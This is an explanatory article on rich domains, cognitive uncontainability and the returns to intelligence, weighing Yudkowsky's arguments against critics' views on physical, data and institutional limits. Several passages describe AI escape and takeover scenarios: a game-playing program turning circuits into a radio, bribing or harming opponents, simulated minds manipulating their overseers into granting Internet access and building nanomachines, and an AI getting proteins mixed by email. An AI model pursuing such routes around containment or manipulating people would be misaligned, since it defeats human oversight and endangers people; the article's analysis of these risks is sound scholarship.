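# Rich domains, cognitive uncontainability and the returns to greater intelligence

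## Games, domains and what it means to bound an agent's options

A rich domain is a setting with more possible strategies than people can search, and with rules that make it hard to exclude outcomes. The term is used in a debate about how much an agent can gain by being smarter than everyone around it, and whether anyone can put a limit on that gain in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that almost every real setting is rich. He thinks people cannot list everything a smarter agent might do, and should distrust any limit they derive from such a list. Some critics answer that physical law, slow experiments and scarce resources limit what extra intelligence can achieve. Others object that claims about strategies nobody can name are impossible to test.

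Yudkowsky set out most of the vocabulary on Arbital, a wiki planned as a successor to Wikipedia. He and others wrote its pages on AI between about 2015 and 2017, according to LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*. The project closed in 2017, and the forum LessWrong has since taken over its contents (*Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*). Some of the pages are unfinished, including *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, which states the central claim and is still marked "Work in progress". A few of the definitions are also too imprecise for the way people later used them.

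### Domains, strategies and optima

A domain consists of possible actions, rules that turn actions into outcomes, and a measure of success. A strategy specifies an action for every situation that can arise in the domain. The search space is the set of all available strategies. An optimum is a strategy that no other strategy beats on the measure of success. In a two-player game, this means a strategy whose worst possible result, across all opponents, is at least as good as that of any other strategy.

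Tic-tac-toe is small enough for us to find the optimum by looking at everything. The board has nine squares, each of them empty or holding an X or an O, so there are at most 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements, and the players can fill the squares in at most 9! = 362,880 orders. A complete search works backwards from the end. Give every finished board a value: +1 if X has a line, −1 if O has one, 0 for a draw. Then step back one move at a time, using the rule

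The value V of a position is the highest V among the positions X can move to if it is X's turn, or the lowest V among the positions O can move to if it is O's turn.

The value of the empty tic-tac-toe board is 0, so X and O each have a strategy that never does worse than a draw. The guarantee covers every sequence of replies that the rules allow, so it holds however intelligent the opponent is. A superintelligent computer has the same empty squares to choose from as a child. It could not surprise a careful player with an undiscovered winning strategy because, as AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* puts it, no such strategy exists.

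A careless player can still lose, though. Suppose X opens in the top-left corner and O answers in the top-right. X takes the bottom-left corner, threatening the left column, and O has to block in the middle of that column. X then takes the bottom-right corner and threatens both the bottom row and the diagonal through the centre, and O can stop only one of them. Against a corner opening, the centre is the only reply that holds the draw. Players who know the proof's result can avoid losing, and in tic-tac-toe that includes most adults who have played a few games.

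Headroom is the gap between the best human performance in a domain and the best performance possible. In tic-tac-toe it is zero, since people already play perfectly. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala asks the general question of how much more capable than humans AI systems can become.

Returns to intelligence are how much more of a goal an agent achieves when its cognitive ability rises and its other resources stay fixed. AISafety.info defines intelligence as the capacity to choose actions that achieve one's goals, which makes some return to intelligence true by definition. To find out how large the return is, we need a separate measure of ability, with money, tools and time held constant. A reader's comment under *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay Yudkowsky posted in 2008, suggests treating wealth as outside the agent and intelligence as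 inside it. The reader admits that this line becomes a convention in awkward cases, such as an agent whose normal level of thinking depends on a drug.

A domain can have a lot of headroom above the best human and still offer poor returns to extra ability, if the better strategies are very hard to find or need resources that the agent doesn't have. The essayist Venkatesh Rao is discussing returns when he writes, in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, that anyone who expects to be twice as successful by being twice as smart may be disappointed. His evidence, the unimpressive life stories of people with record IQ scores, is anecdotal. It also concerns only differences between humans, so it has no bearing on the headroom above all of them.

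### Why chess is different

The backward search works for chess in principle, but nobody can carry it out. Each side has 20 possible first moves, so there are 400 possible positions after one move each and more than 100 million possible sequences after three moves each. People therefore play without knowing the optimal strategy, and a stronger player can keep finding moves that a weaker one overlooked.

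Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, considers a novice playing a powerful chess program. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, and is almost certain to lose, with no idea how. But the novice knows that the program won't do anything outside the game, such as reaching out and upsetting the board.

### Rich and poor domains

Yudkowsky's definition of a rich domain has a part for each half of the novice's situation. Measured against what people can work out, a domain is richer the more fully it meets two conditions:

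1. we cannot find all of the best strategies, because there are too many to go through and they follow no simple pattern, and
2. what we know of its rules gives us no easy way to show that an event cannot happen or that a goal is out of an agent's reach.

A poor domain, which Yudkowsky calls "narrow", is one that we can search exhaustively or bound by proof or well-tested law. Richness comes in degrees and depends on the observer's abilities, since a small child cannot exhaustively search even tic-tac-toe.

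Chess meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on whether we mean the game alone or the game as people play it in the real world. Yudkowsky's *Logical game* describes a "logical" chess in which the rules are the only laws of physics. The universe consists of the board and two "Cartesian" players, minds outside the physical world that do nothing except choose moves. We can prove limits on every possible player in a line or two from the rules. A bishop that starts on a light square never reaches a dark one. No player ever has more than nine queens, since there is one at the start and there are eight pawns to promote. No sequence of moves affects anything beyond the 64 squares. Logical chess therefore fails the second condition and is not rich. Yudkowsky considers real-world chess rich because a real player can also bribe, drug or shoot the opponent, or rearrange the pieces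 while the opponent looks away.

Sorting the two games this way requires a charitable reading of the second condition. Nobody has proved whether White can force a win from the starting position, so the rules of chess give us no easy bound for that goal. The condition must mean something like "we can bound the outcomes that matter to us", and someone who cares only about winning the game could reasonably put logical chess in the other category.

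A rich domain must also meet both conditions, as in Yudkowsky's definition. AISafety.info joins them with "or", gives chess as an example of the first, and adds that any domain where people keep discovering better strategies is necessarily rich. Logical chess is therefore rich under AISafety.info's definition but poor under Yudkowsky's. Meeting just one condition supports only the conclusion that a smarter player may beat us at the game. Both are needed to support the more alarming conclusion that we can't say what else a smarter player might do.

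Yudkowsky also gives a spectrum, which runs from the poorest domain to the richest:

logical tic-tac-toe → logical chess → logical go → real-world tic-tac-toe → the human brain → the Internet → the real world

Yudkowsky's ranking of domains by richness has no units. In the first three entries, players can only make moves the rules allow, and the search space grows from one game to the next (go has far more positions than chess). The fourth entry is a tiny game again, but it is richer because the board is in a real room with people, wiring and money. Yudkowsky writes that a perfect tic-tac-toe program can only draw against a competent human unless it can use its own transistors as a radio, get onto the Internet and pay a bystander to punch the human in the face.

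The only domain he treats as indisputably poor is logical tic-tac-toe, because in the real universe everything interacts with everything else. Even a pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the Moon. According to Arbital's page on real-world domains, however, this pull seems not to be usefully controllable, because no agent could isolate an effect of it to exploit. A causal connection gives an agent an option only if the agent can steer it, so the argument for richness has to show that such connections exist.

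### Cognitive uncontainability

An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain, relative to us, when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind or predict precisely what it can and cannot do. It is strongly uncontainable when it uses facts we don't know, so that we would not expect its strategy to work even if somebody showed it to us. For example, someone in the Middle Ages who was shown the blueprint of an air conditioner would not expect the machine to cool a house.

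Richness describes a domain as it looks to us, whereas uncontainability also depends on the agent. The same chess program is uncontainable for the novice on the board but containable in the wider world. An agent can also be uncontainable without being smarter than us. Yudkowsky points out that a program may surprise people by searching a region of the space that they handle badly, even if it is less competent than they are overall. He thinks that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. If he is right, a surprising solution is good evidence that the search space held something people had missed, but rather weak evidence about the general ability of whatever found it.

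No agent is strongly uncontainable in every domain. As *Strong uncontainability* notes, we can contain every agent in formal tic-tac-toe, at least if there is no real opponent to manipulate. Anyone who claims that an agent is strongly uncontainable therefore has to specify the domain and give reasons that apply to it.

### Vingean uncertainty

The idea that a weaker mind cannot foresee a stronger one's choices came to Yudkowsky from fiction. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge told the anecdote in *True Names and Other Dangers*. Yudkowsky's short version, in Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, is that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author would have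 to be that smart to know how such a character would think.

Yudkowsky's standard example outside fiction is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in a 1997 match, as *Chess and Informatics* records. If you could always predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play chess at least as well as it did by making those moves yourself. So when the programmers built a machine that played better than they did, they gave up the ability to intuit its moves. They still knew that it would try to win, and the stronger it became, the more confident they could be that it would. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind, in which we are unsure what a smarter agent will do but confident that it will succeed.

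A thought experiment on the same page distinguishes this from ordinary ignorance. You play chess against Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, write down a probability for every legal move. A second player, RandomBlue, picks each move at random using the probabilities you assign. You have the same expectations about each player's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and think you have a fair chance against RandomBlue. Unlike an ideal reasoner, you can't work out everything that follows from your beliefs about each move, so your prediction of the result contains information that your predictions of single moves leave out.

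The difference shows when a move surprises you. If RandomBlue plays a move you thought unlikely, its random draw has probably landed on a bad one, and you expect to win sooner. If Deep Blue plays a move z where you had expected x, it estimated a higher chance of winning from z. Most likely it found an advantage you missed, and your own prospects have got worse. According to a page hosted by the Future of Life Institute, Go professionals playing DeepMind's program AlphaGo expected a strong opponent to build a visible lead in territory early, and took some of its moves for mistakes. AlphaGo was maximizing its chance of winning, which turned out not to require an early lead.

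Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play, because in a game like tic-tac-toe we already know the best moves and can predict a perfect player well enough. A reader objected there that a person with enough paper could carry out every step of Deep Blue's program by hand and so predict each move exactly. That is correct, and it shows that the principle concerns what observers can foresee by their own skill in a useful amount of time, and doesn't imply that the machine's behaviour is unknowable in itself.

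Another objection concerns the confidence about outcomes in Vingean uncertainty. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky finds it remarkable that a passenger in an unfamiliar city can know that a friend will drive them to the airport without being able to guess any of the turns. A commenter replied that the same is true of every thermostat, since we know what temperature the room will be but not when the heating will switch on. The commenter seems right that the pattern doesn't require great intelligence. We only need to know the system's goal and have good reason to think the system can reach it. The passenger knows that the friend wants to get to the airport, plans competently and knows the streets, and Kasparov's opponents could look up his record. If nobody has yet watched a smarter agent at work, there is no such record, and any confidence that it will succeed has to come from an argument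 about the domain.

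## The case that the real world is too rich to bound

Yudkowsky never set out his argument about the domain as a numbered list. Drawing on Arbital and his later essays, its strongest version has four premises:

1. Almost every real problem connects to the rest of the world through people, machines and materials, so an agent can often reach its goal by a route outside the problem as we first described it.
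2. We know only some of the rules that govern those connections, so we usually can't derive from them what is impossible.
3. A smarter agent searches options that we don't examine, and may know or work out facts that we lack.
4. An agent looking for the best option will take one that we missed whenever it rates that option above everything on our list.

So the agent's best option may be one we haven't thought of, and we can't say in advance how much it would achieve.

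A little notation shows why a list of options gives no limit. Write S for all the strategies available to the agent, L for the ones we have listed, and V for how much a strategy achieves. L is part of S, so

highest V in S ≥ highest V in L.

A list therefore gives a lower bound on what the agent can achieve, and making the list longer can only raise that bound. An upper bound requires either a complete list, as in tic-tac-toe, or a law that covers every member of S, including those nobody has thought of. For example, we can prove that a bishop never moves to a square of the other colour. The argument depends mainly on premise 2, because if we knew all the laws of a fully connected world, we might still be able to prove upper bounds. The two sides of the inequality can also be equal, so the argument doesn't show that the unlisted options are much better than the listed ones.

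### Chess in a real room

Arbital's page on real-world domains lists a dozen things a player could do to win a real game of chess. The mildest is to play a legal move that this particular opponent is likely to answer badly. Suppose one move guarantees a draw, while another wins against every reply except one that is very hard to see. The backward search that solves tic-tac-toe assumes the best possible reply, so it picks the draw. But if the opponent finds the hard reply only one time in twenty, the other move wins 95% of the time. Knowing something about the opponent's mind can therefore change the best strategy, even when the player considers only legal moves.

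The other options do leave it. Besides drugging or shooting the opponent or switching the pieces, the player can annoy the opponent, try to cause a memory error, offer candy or easy wins in future games, pay the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. The most elaborate plan starts, like the tic-tac-toe program's, with circuits that act as a radio. The player then builds a smarter agent on the Internet, which develops molecular nanotechnology and makes it look as if the player won. An automated search did once turn a circuit into a radio receiver, but the rest of the plan remains fiction. Finally, the player can find an entirely different way to get whatever the win was meant to achieve.

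A person thought of all twelve strategies, and tournament organisers already guard against several of them, so the list is no evidence that there are strategies people can't think of. It is better evidence for premise 1, because the strategies off the board involve psychology, pharmacology and electronics, and nobody has a complete theory of the first two. Many of the options also need resources. A bribe takes money, and shooting someone takes a gun and the physical means to fire it. Critics of the argument stress that cleverness alone doesn't supply these.

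### The air conditioner

Yudkowsky's air conditioner example, which he has set in the 10th, 11th and 13th centuries with nearly the same details, illustrates the part of premise 3 about facts. Someone from the 10th century who was asked how people a thousand years later might cool their houses would understand the problem. They might suggest sensible answers, such as moving somewhere cooler or running a stream through the living room. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, and releases that heat outdoors. The fluid then expands and becomes cold enough to absorb heat from the room. To see that this works, a person has to know how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. Without that knowledge, someone who drew the exact blueprint by luck would have no reason to prefer it to any other design.

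More time to think helps us find a strategy we have overlooked, but it helps much less when the strategy's merit depends on a fact we don't have. A demonstration would show that the strategy works, since anyone can feel cold air, but by then it has already been carried out.

People in the 10th century had much the same brains as people in the 20th. Yudkowsky thinks this strengthens his case, because a gap arose even within one species. But it also means the two groups differed mainly in knowledge, so the example is little evidence of what greater intelligence can do. The knowledge came from centuries of experiments, and the compressor came from factories that didn't exist in the 10th century. To apply the example to a smarter agent, Yudkowsky must also claim that such an agent could acquire facts we lack without taking centuries.

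### General arguments for and against

Yudkowsky gives two general reasons to expect strong uncontainability, where the agent relies on facts we don't know. One is that some domains are still partly unknown to us. His main example is human psychology, which is complicated, has many unmapped pathways, and has often surprised the people who found ways to exploit it. *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists optical illusions, hypnosis, psychosis, mania and afterimages from bright lights. These show that the brain can respond to its inputs in ways its owner wouldn't guess, though none of them gives one person reliable control over another.

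His other reason is induction from history. People in the 10th century could not have put limits on what the 20th century would be able to do, and he asks why we should be the first generation to know the real laws of the universe. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, similarly argues that since the most extreme abilities of people alive today already surprise us, a superintelligent AI should surprise us more.

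The historical record is more mixed than Yudkowsky's induction suggests, because new knowledge has also removed options. Medieval alchemists thought they could turn lead into gold, and chemistry later ruled their methods out. New theories have also tended to preserve the well-tested results of old ones. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, barely changes Newton's prediction for a falling apple. On this record, most future surprises should come in areas where measurements are few or poor, which describes psychology far better than chemistry.

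Yudkowsky himself gives chemistry as an example of an argument on the other side. We have observed its rules very precisely and know how they arise from the behaviour of molecules, so we can be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79, and chemical reactions rearrange electrons without touching the nucleus. This limit covers every chemical recipe, including those nobody has written down, but it rules out only chemical methods. An agent could still mine gold, buy it, steal it or knock protons out of lead in a particle accelerator. To limit how much gold the agent ends up with, we would need a law that covers all of these routes together.

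His other counterargument starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of alien civilizations in a universe that seems old and large enough to have produced many. If some undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel to places nobody had visited before, civilizations from a much larger region of space could have reached us, and their absence would be even harder to explain. Their absence is therefore evidence against such physics. Yudkowsky considers this evidence weak. It also bears only on powers whose effects would be visible from far away, so it doesn't count against the existence of an easy way to manipulate people.

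### One chance in three

On Arbital, Yudkowsky replaced the vague "almost all" and "might be" with a number. He writes that we should give any superintelligence at least a 1/3 probability of being cognitively uncontainable if its options are more complicated than those of a Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle. Such an oracle only reports whether a mathematical statement has a proof from the standard axioms of set theory.

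The page gives no derivation of the 1/3 figure, no survey of cases and no reason to prefer it to 1/10 or 9/10. The claim that "almost all real-world domains are rich" is about problems, while the version with the number is about how confident we should be that we can bound an agent, so someone could accept either one and reject the other.

For a superintelligence with full access to the Internet, 1/3 looks low, if anything. Even Deep Blue is uncontainable on the chessboard for most people. The number matters more for machines that engineers have deliberately restricted, such as one that can only answer multiple-choice questions. There, it implies that the engineers should be at most two-thirds sure that they have bounded the machine's options. Because the engineers' picture of the world is incomplete, the premises support some doubt about such designs, but they don't establish how much.

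Yudkowsky seems not to have settled on a probability. In a list of open questions, he asks how confident people could reasonably be that they have really contained an AI in a software sandbox without rich output channels, and whether the answer is more like 20% or 80%. An answer of 80% would exceed the two-thirds limit, at least if containing the AI depends on bounding its options. It seems best to read 1/3 as meaning "too likely to ignore". It is also unclear what observation would count against that figure, and some critics see this as a reason to reject the whole approach.

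Arbital's draft notes apply the rule to AI design. Anyone who builds an agent because they believe they have found an exception to it fails the "Omni Test", which requires a design to stay safe even if the AI suddenly became all-knowing and all-powerful.

### Later statements

*AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, uses the argument against the safety plan of having people inspect an AI's proposals before carrying them out. He writes that a powerful AI searches options that people don't, and that its outputs pass through a huge and partly unknown world before they have consequences. He adds that any plan we couldn't already make ourselves must depend on at least one fact we lack, which is that these actions lead to that result. In a revised copy hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he concludes that if we can fully understand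 an AI's actions in a domain beforehand, the AI must be much weaker than humans in that domain.

This seems too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Mathematicians regularly follow proofs they could not have discovered, and the provability oracle is an exception to Yudkowsky's own claim for much the same reason. We can check a proof because we know all the rules of inference. But the plans he has in mind depend on things like how a new drug acts on the body or how a rumour moves through a market, and nobody knows all the rules for those.

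*AGI ruin* is also more confident than Arbital. It argues that people who fight a superintelligence in a domain as complicated and poorly understood as the human mind should expect to lose to a strategy whose success they wouldn't understand even if they saw it. The premises above only deny that we have a ceiling. Expecting to lose also requires believing that good unlisted strategies exist and that the agent will find them in time, and a list of illusions and afterimages gives only modest support for that.

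Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the case for general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", addresses the objections that a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics and would need a long time to build a decisive technological lead, according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*. Lawfare's review says the book defines superintelligence as exceeding every human at almost every mental task. One of the book's premises is that no law of physics keeps silicon minds below biological ones. This is again a claim that there is no ceiling, and it leaves open how far above us such a mind would be.

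### How much a mind can learn from little data

The air conditioner example does not show how a smarter agent would learn facts that we lack. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) suggests that it could infer them from far less data than people need.

In the story, humans stand for an AI, and the aliens who simulate their world stand for us. People have an average IQ of 140, and one day the stars begin to change at a rate of one a second, each becoming 256 times brighter or dimmer. Treated as bits, the changes form a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits in each, or 4,194,304 bits in all, which take about a month and a half to arrive. Scientists have ten years to study this grid before the next one comes. Their best theory is that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and from later grids they work out how the objects move. Humanity turns out to live in a simulation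 run by slow and not very intelligent aliens. People learn the aliens' psychology, persuade them to grant Internet access, and get one of them to mix proteins that assemble into nanomachines. This takes half a billion years of human time, which is three days for the aliens.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his sensory data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence that updated its beliefs perfectly, watching a falling apple through a webcam, would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

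He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can infer from finite data. One extra bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose that hypotheses with a total probability of p predict that the next bit will be 1, and the rest predict 0. With probability p the bit is 1 and eliminates a share 1 − p of the probability. With probability 1 − p it is 0 and eliminates p. The expected share eliminated is

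p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

which is highest when p = 1/2, and then equals 1/2. At that rate, twenty bits are enough to pick one hypothesis out of a million equally likely ones, and the first grid in the story has more than four million bits. Yudkowsky's reply to people who cite the limit is that it is far too high to reassure anyone. The power output of a supernova has a limit too.

The same formula helps explain the main criticism. If an observer is already 99% sure of the next bit, p is 0.99 and the expected share eliminated falls to about 2%. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argues that most frames of a falling apple are like this. A mind learns a great deal from the first few frames, perhaps including that objects exist and move in three dimensions. But once it knows that the apple accelerates at a constant rate, frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

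The evidence for gravity is also far too faint for a webcam. Two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. After ten seconds each would have moved a little over a nanometre, and a gentle breeze pushes on them several billion times harder. (titotal's figure for the movement is about ten times smaller, apparently because of a slip in dividing by the apple's mass, but both distances are invisible.) Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in the 18th century with a 160 kg ball, a sensitive torsion balance and a cage to keep out draughts. On a webcam, two apples fall side by side and show no sign of pulling on each other, which on its face counts against Newton. To explain the fall by gravity, the mind has to suppose that an object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view lies off screen, when it would be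 simpler to suppose that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship.

titotal ends with a trick. The two images in the post, an apple and some grass, came from computer graphics, and the software behind them contained no law of gravity at all. A mind that inferred general relativity from them would have been wrong about where they came from.

Defenders of the story can point out that the equations of general relativity probably fit into a kilobyte, while a real photograph contains megabytes and plenty of background detail. But a hypothesis that predicts the photograph also has to describe a camera, a planet and an apple tree, and describing those takes much more space than the equations do. The two sides are also partly discussing different claims. titotal mostly attacks the idea that the AI would assign a high probability to Newton's theory and a decent one to Einstein's, but Yudkowsky wrote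 only that Einstein's would be under consideration. That claim may well be true, because a mind with enough computing power could write down every short set of equations. But it could do that without looking at an apple, so it would have learned nothing about gravity from the apple.

As titotal concedes, a real AI would not have to start from an apple, because it could read what people have already measured. For premise 3, the more useful question is how much undiscovered knowledge those measurements contain. In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that emails DNA sequences to a company, has proteins sent back, and gets someone to mix them into a tiny factory. He recalls critics asking how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold without a planet-sized computer. DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 has since learned to predict most protein shapes on ordinary hardware. The existing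 data held more than those critics supposed, though laboratories had spent decades measuring the structures the program learned from.

The LessWrong post *Limits to Learning* treats data as a fundamental limit on what people call intelligence. It notes that crows, elephants, dolphins and octopuses reached similar levels of intelligence on distant branches of the tree of life. *But won't we run out of data*, in the online supplement to the 2025 book, predicts that a shortage of training data would slow AI companies only until someone invents methods that need less. Better methods can extract more from a faint trace in the data, but they can't help where there is no trace, as with the gravitational pull between two apples in webcam footage.

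### Strategies we can't foresee and strategies we could never understand

A strategy can be beyond us in several ways. We may not think of it but would see its merit if someone pointed it out, as with a clever chess move. We may look at it and see no merit until someone supplies the missing facts, as with the air conditioner. Or no explanation might ever be enough, just as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee.

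Yudkowsky raises the chimpanzee comparison as an open question, and his other writing suggests that he doesn't rely on it. In *AGI ruin*, he supposes that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably use its simple, robust ideas to build a safe superintelligence in six months. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the book's supplement, calls it increasingly unlikely that any everyday aspect of human life is impossible to understand even in principle. His claim that we can't bound an agent requires only that it have strategies we fail to foresee or recognise beforehand.

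The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood. Part of his case comes from computing. A simple computer with enough time and memory can run any program that a more powerful one can, and he thinks minds are alike in this respect. Another mind may be faster or remember more, but in his view people can make up the difference with machines. He equates the claim that people cannot explain some part of reality with belief in the supernatural.

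Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, argues that human concepts have deep limits. Brains use more energy for their weight than almost any other organ, so evolution should have given us little more mental ability than our ancestors needed. If a complete science requires abilities that were of no use on the savanna and don't come as a by-product of useful ones, we probably lack them. Wolpert and Deutsch disagree about the by-products, because Deutsch thinks the ability to explain is a single general capacity that covers everything once a species has it.

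Wolpert also points to other species, none of which can grasp all of our science. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if all n cases so far have been the same, the probability that the next will be too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). With billions of species, this makes it almost certain that some science is beyond humans too. Wolpert admits that the argument is crude. The same rule, applied before anyone had developed mathematics, would have wrongly implied that humans almost certainly never would.

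Wolpert's more original argument is about the form of human mathematics. Every statement and proof is a finite string of symbols from a finite set, as is every sentence of human language. He suspects that this reflects our own limits and may tell us little about reality. He adds that computer science describes an endless hierarchy of machines, each able to easily solve problems that are practically impossible for the machines below it. But the higher machines depend on "oracles" that answer certain questions instantly, and nobody knows how to build one. An AI that runs on digital computers also works with finite strings of symbols and has no oracle. If Wolpert is right about these limits, they would seem to apply to such an AI as well as to us, so they are weak grounds for thinking that we could never understand its strategies.

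If Deutsch is right, people could eventually understand any strategy that a smarter agent used, but he puts no limit on how long that might take. By his standard, people in the 10th century were able to understand an air conditioner, yet it took about a thousand years before anyone knew enough to explain one.

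## The case that physical limits, experiments and access cap the returns

Critics of the argument from richness point out that the air conditioner took experiments and factories as well as ideas. They treat intelligence as one input among several and expect shortages of the others to limit its returns.

### Intelligence as a factor of production

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, puts this view in economic terms in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Economists call labour, land and capital "factors of production", and ask how much extra output one more unit of a factor brings while the others stay fixed. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei suggests asking, in the same way, how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

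He names five things that can run short:

- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace. Experiments often have to follow one another, because each builds on the last, so a large project may have a minimum length.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Predictability.** Some systems are so complex or chaotic that a very powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead than we can.
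- **People.** Laws, clinical trial rules and habits slow down the use of things that already work.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

A short calculation shows how much one slow step matters. Suppose a fraction f of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments, and an AI does everything else s times faster. The whole project then goes

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

times faster. If waiting takes up a fifth of the time, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster finishes the project about five times sooner, and no increase in s can take it past five.

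The formula assumes that intelligence can't shorten the waiting. Amodei thinks it often can, given time. He expects the other factors to limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but expects AI to find more and more ways round them later, for instance by replacing an experiment on animals with one in a dish. Only physical law is absolute in his account. He predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold speed-up. Amodei doesn't claim that the bottlenecks are unavoidable, though a commenter on the LessWrong page *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of them. He and Yudkowsky seem to disagree mainly about how long it would take to find and use ways round the bottlenecks.

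Amodei also expects AI systems to build better AI systems, but he thinks this will matter less than people imagine, because the other factors would still limit what the better systems achieve. The review *On the Adolescence of Technology* explains that his follow-up essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, turns from the benefits of AI to its dangers. In a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said the technology had advanced about as fast as he expected, give or take a year or two. That supports his forecast of how quickly AI would become capable, but it doesn't test his list of factors that limit what capable AI can get done.

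### Institutions and permission

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) attribute the limits mainly to people. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguish the invention of new methods, the development of products that use them, and the spread of those products through society, which each move at their own pace. They argue that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do because institutions and regulators change slowly. They also consider benchmark and exam scores a poor guide to economic effects, since a high score shows progress in methods but is little evidence of whether a product is useful.

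In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan notes that radiologists still have jobs, although nobody seems to have identified a capability at which they outperform AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. He also cites the internet as a precedent, since most office work now passes through it, which would once have sounded crazy, but the change took decades and had only small effects on productivity.

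In a later guide on their site AI as Normal Technology, the two argue that many limits on the power of an AI system lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They don't predict that progress will stop, and they accept that their framework may eventually need revising. According to a participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Such dated conditions are rare in this debate, but this one would mostly test how fast useful products arrive, and they could arrive slowly whether the limit on the returns to intelligence is low or high.

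Narayanan and Kapoor write that these limits are external "and should be", which combines a description with a recommendation. Building a factory takes time regardless of what anyone wants. A rule that two people must approve a transaction limits an agent only as long as both people follow it. Yudkowsky counts those people as part of the domain, like the referee whom a chess player might bribe. The history of electricity is weak evidence about whether such rules would hold against an agent with goals of its own, which might look for ways around them. It is better evidence about AI that people use as a tool.

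### Foresight, feedback and missing data

In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that extra brainpower helps less the further ahead a plan reaches, because the world is chaotic and small errors grow. If so, an AI pursuing a long-term plan would have only a modest advantage over people who plan for themselves and use AI for the short tasks along the way. On their argument, AI could still be far better than people at writing code or designing a molecule, but they doubt it would have a large advantage in running a company or a country over many years.

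Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews the case for limits on the returns to intelligence, alongside research on human experts. He treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from few observations, which actions will further one's goals. He examines the view that being smarter is of little use beyond some point, because an agent in an unpredictable world soon needs exponentially more resources to evaluate the growing number of possibilities. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, similarly argues that no physically possible computer could evaluate every outcome in an open environment.

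Research on experts suggests that a lack of feedback also limits learning. Experts mostly recognise situations rather than reason through every option. Sotala retells the case of a firefighter who ordered his crew out of a burning house just before the floor collapsed. He didn't know the house had a basement or that the fire was in it, but the kitchen was too hot and too quiet for an ordinary kitchen fire, and water had little effect on the flames. People acquire this kind of skill by practising and finding out how they did. Without that feedback, experienced practitioners may be hardly better than beginners. A 1992 survey that Sotala cites found good performance among weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges, and bad performance among clinical psychologists, stockbrokers and parole officers. Forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, but parole officers never learn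 what a prisoner who stayed in prison would have done outside.

The survey's finding that stockbrokers do badly has two possible explanations. They may get poor feedback, in which case a mind that learned more from each outcome could do much better. Or prices may be close to unpredictable, which would leave very little room for improvement. Sotala concludes that the limits on prediction are real, but that nothing shows humans are close to them. He thinks AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence, and might do so quickly.

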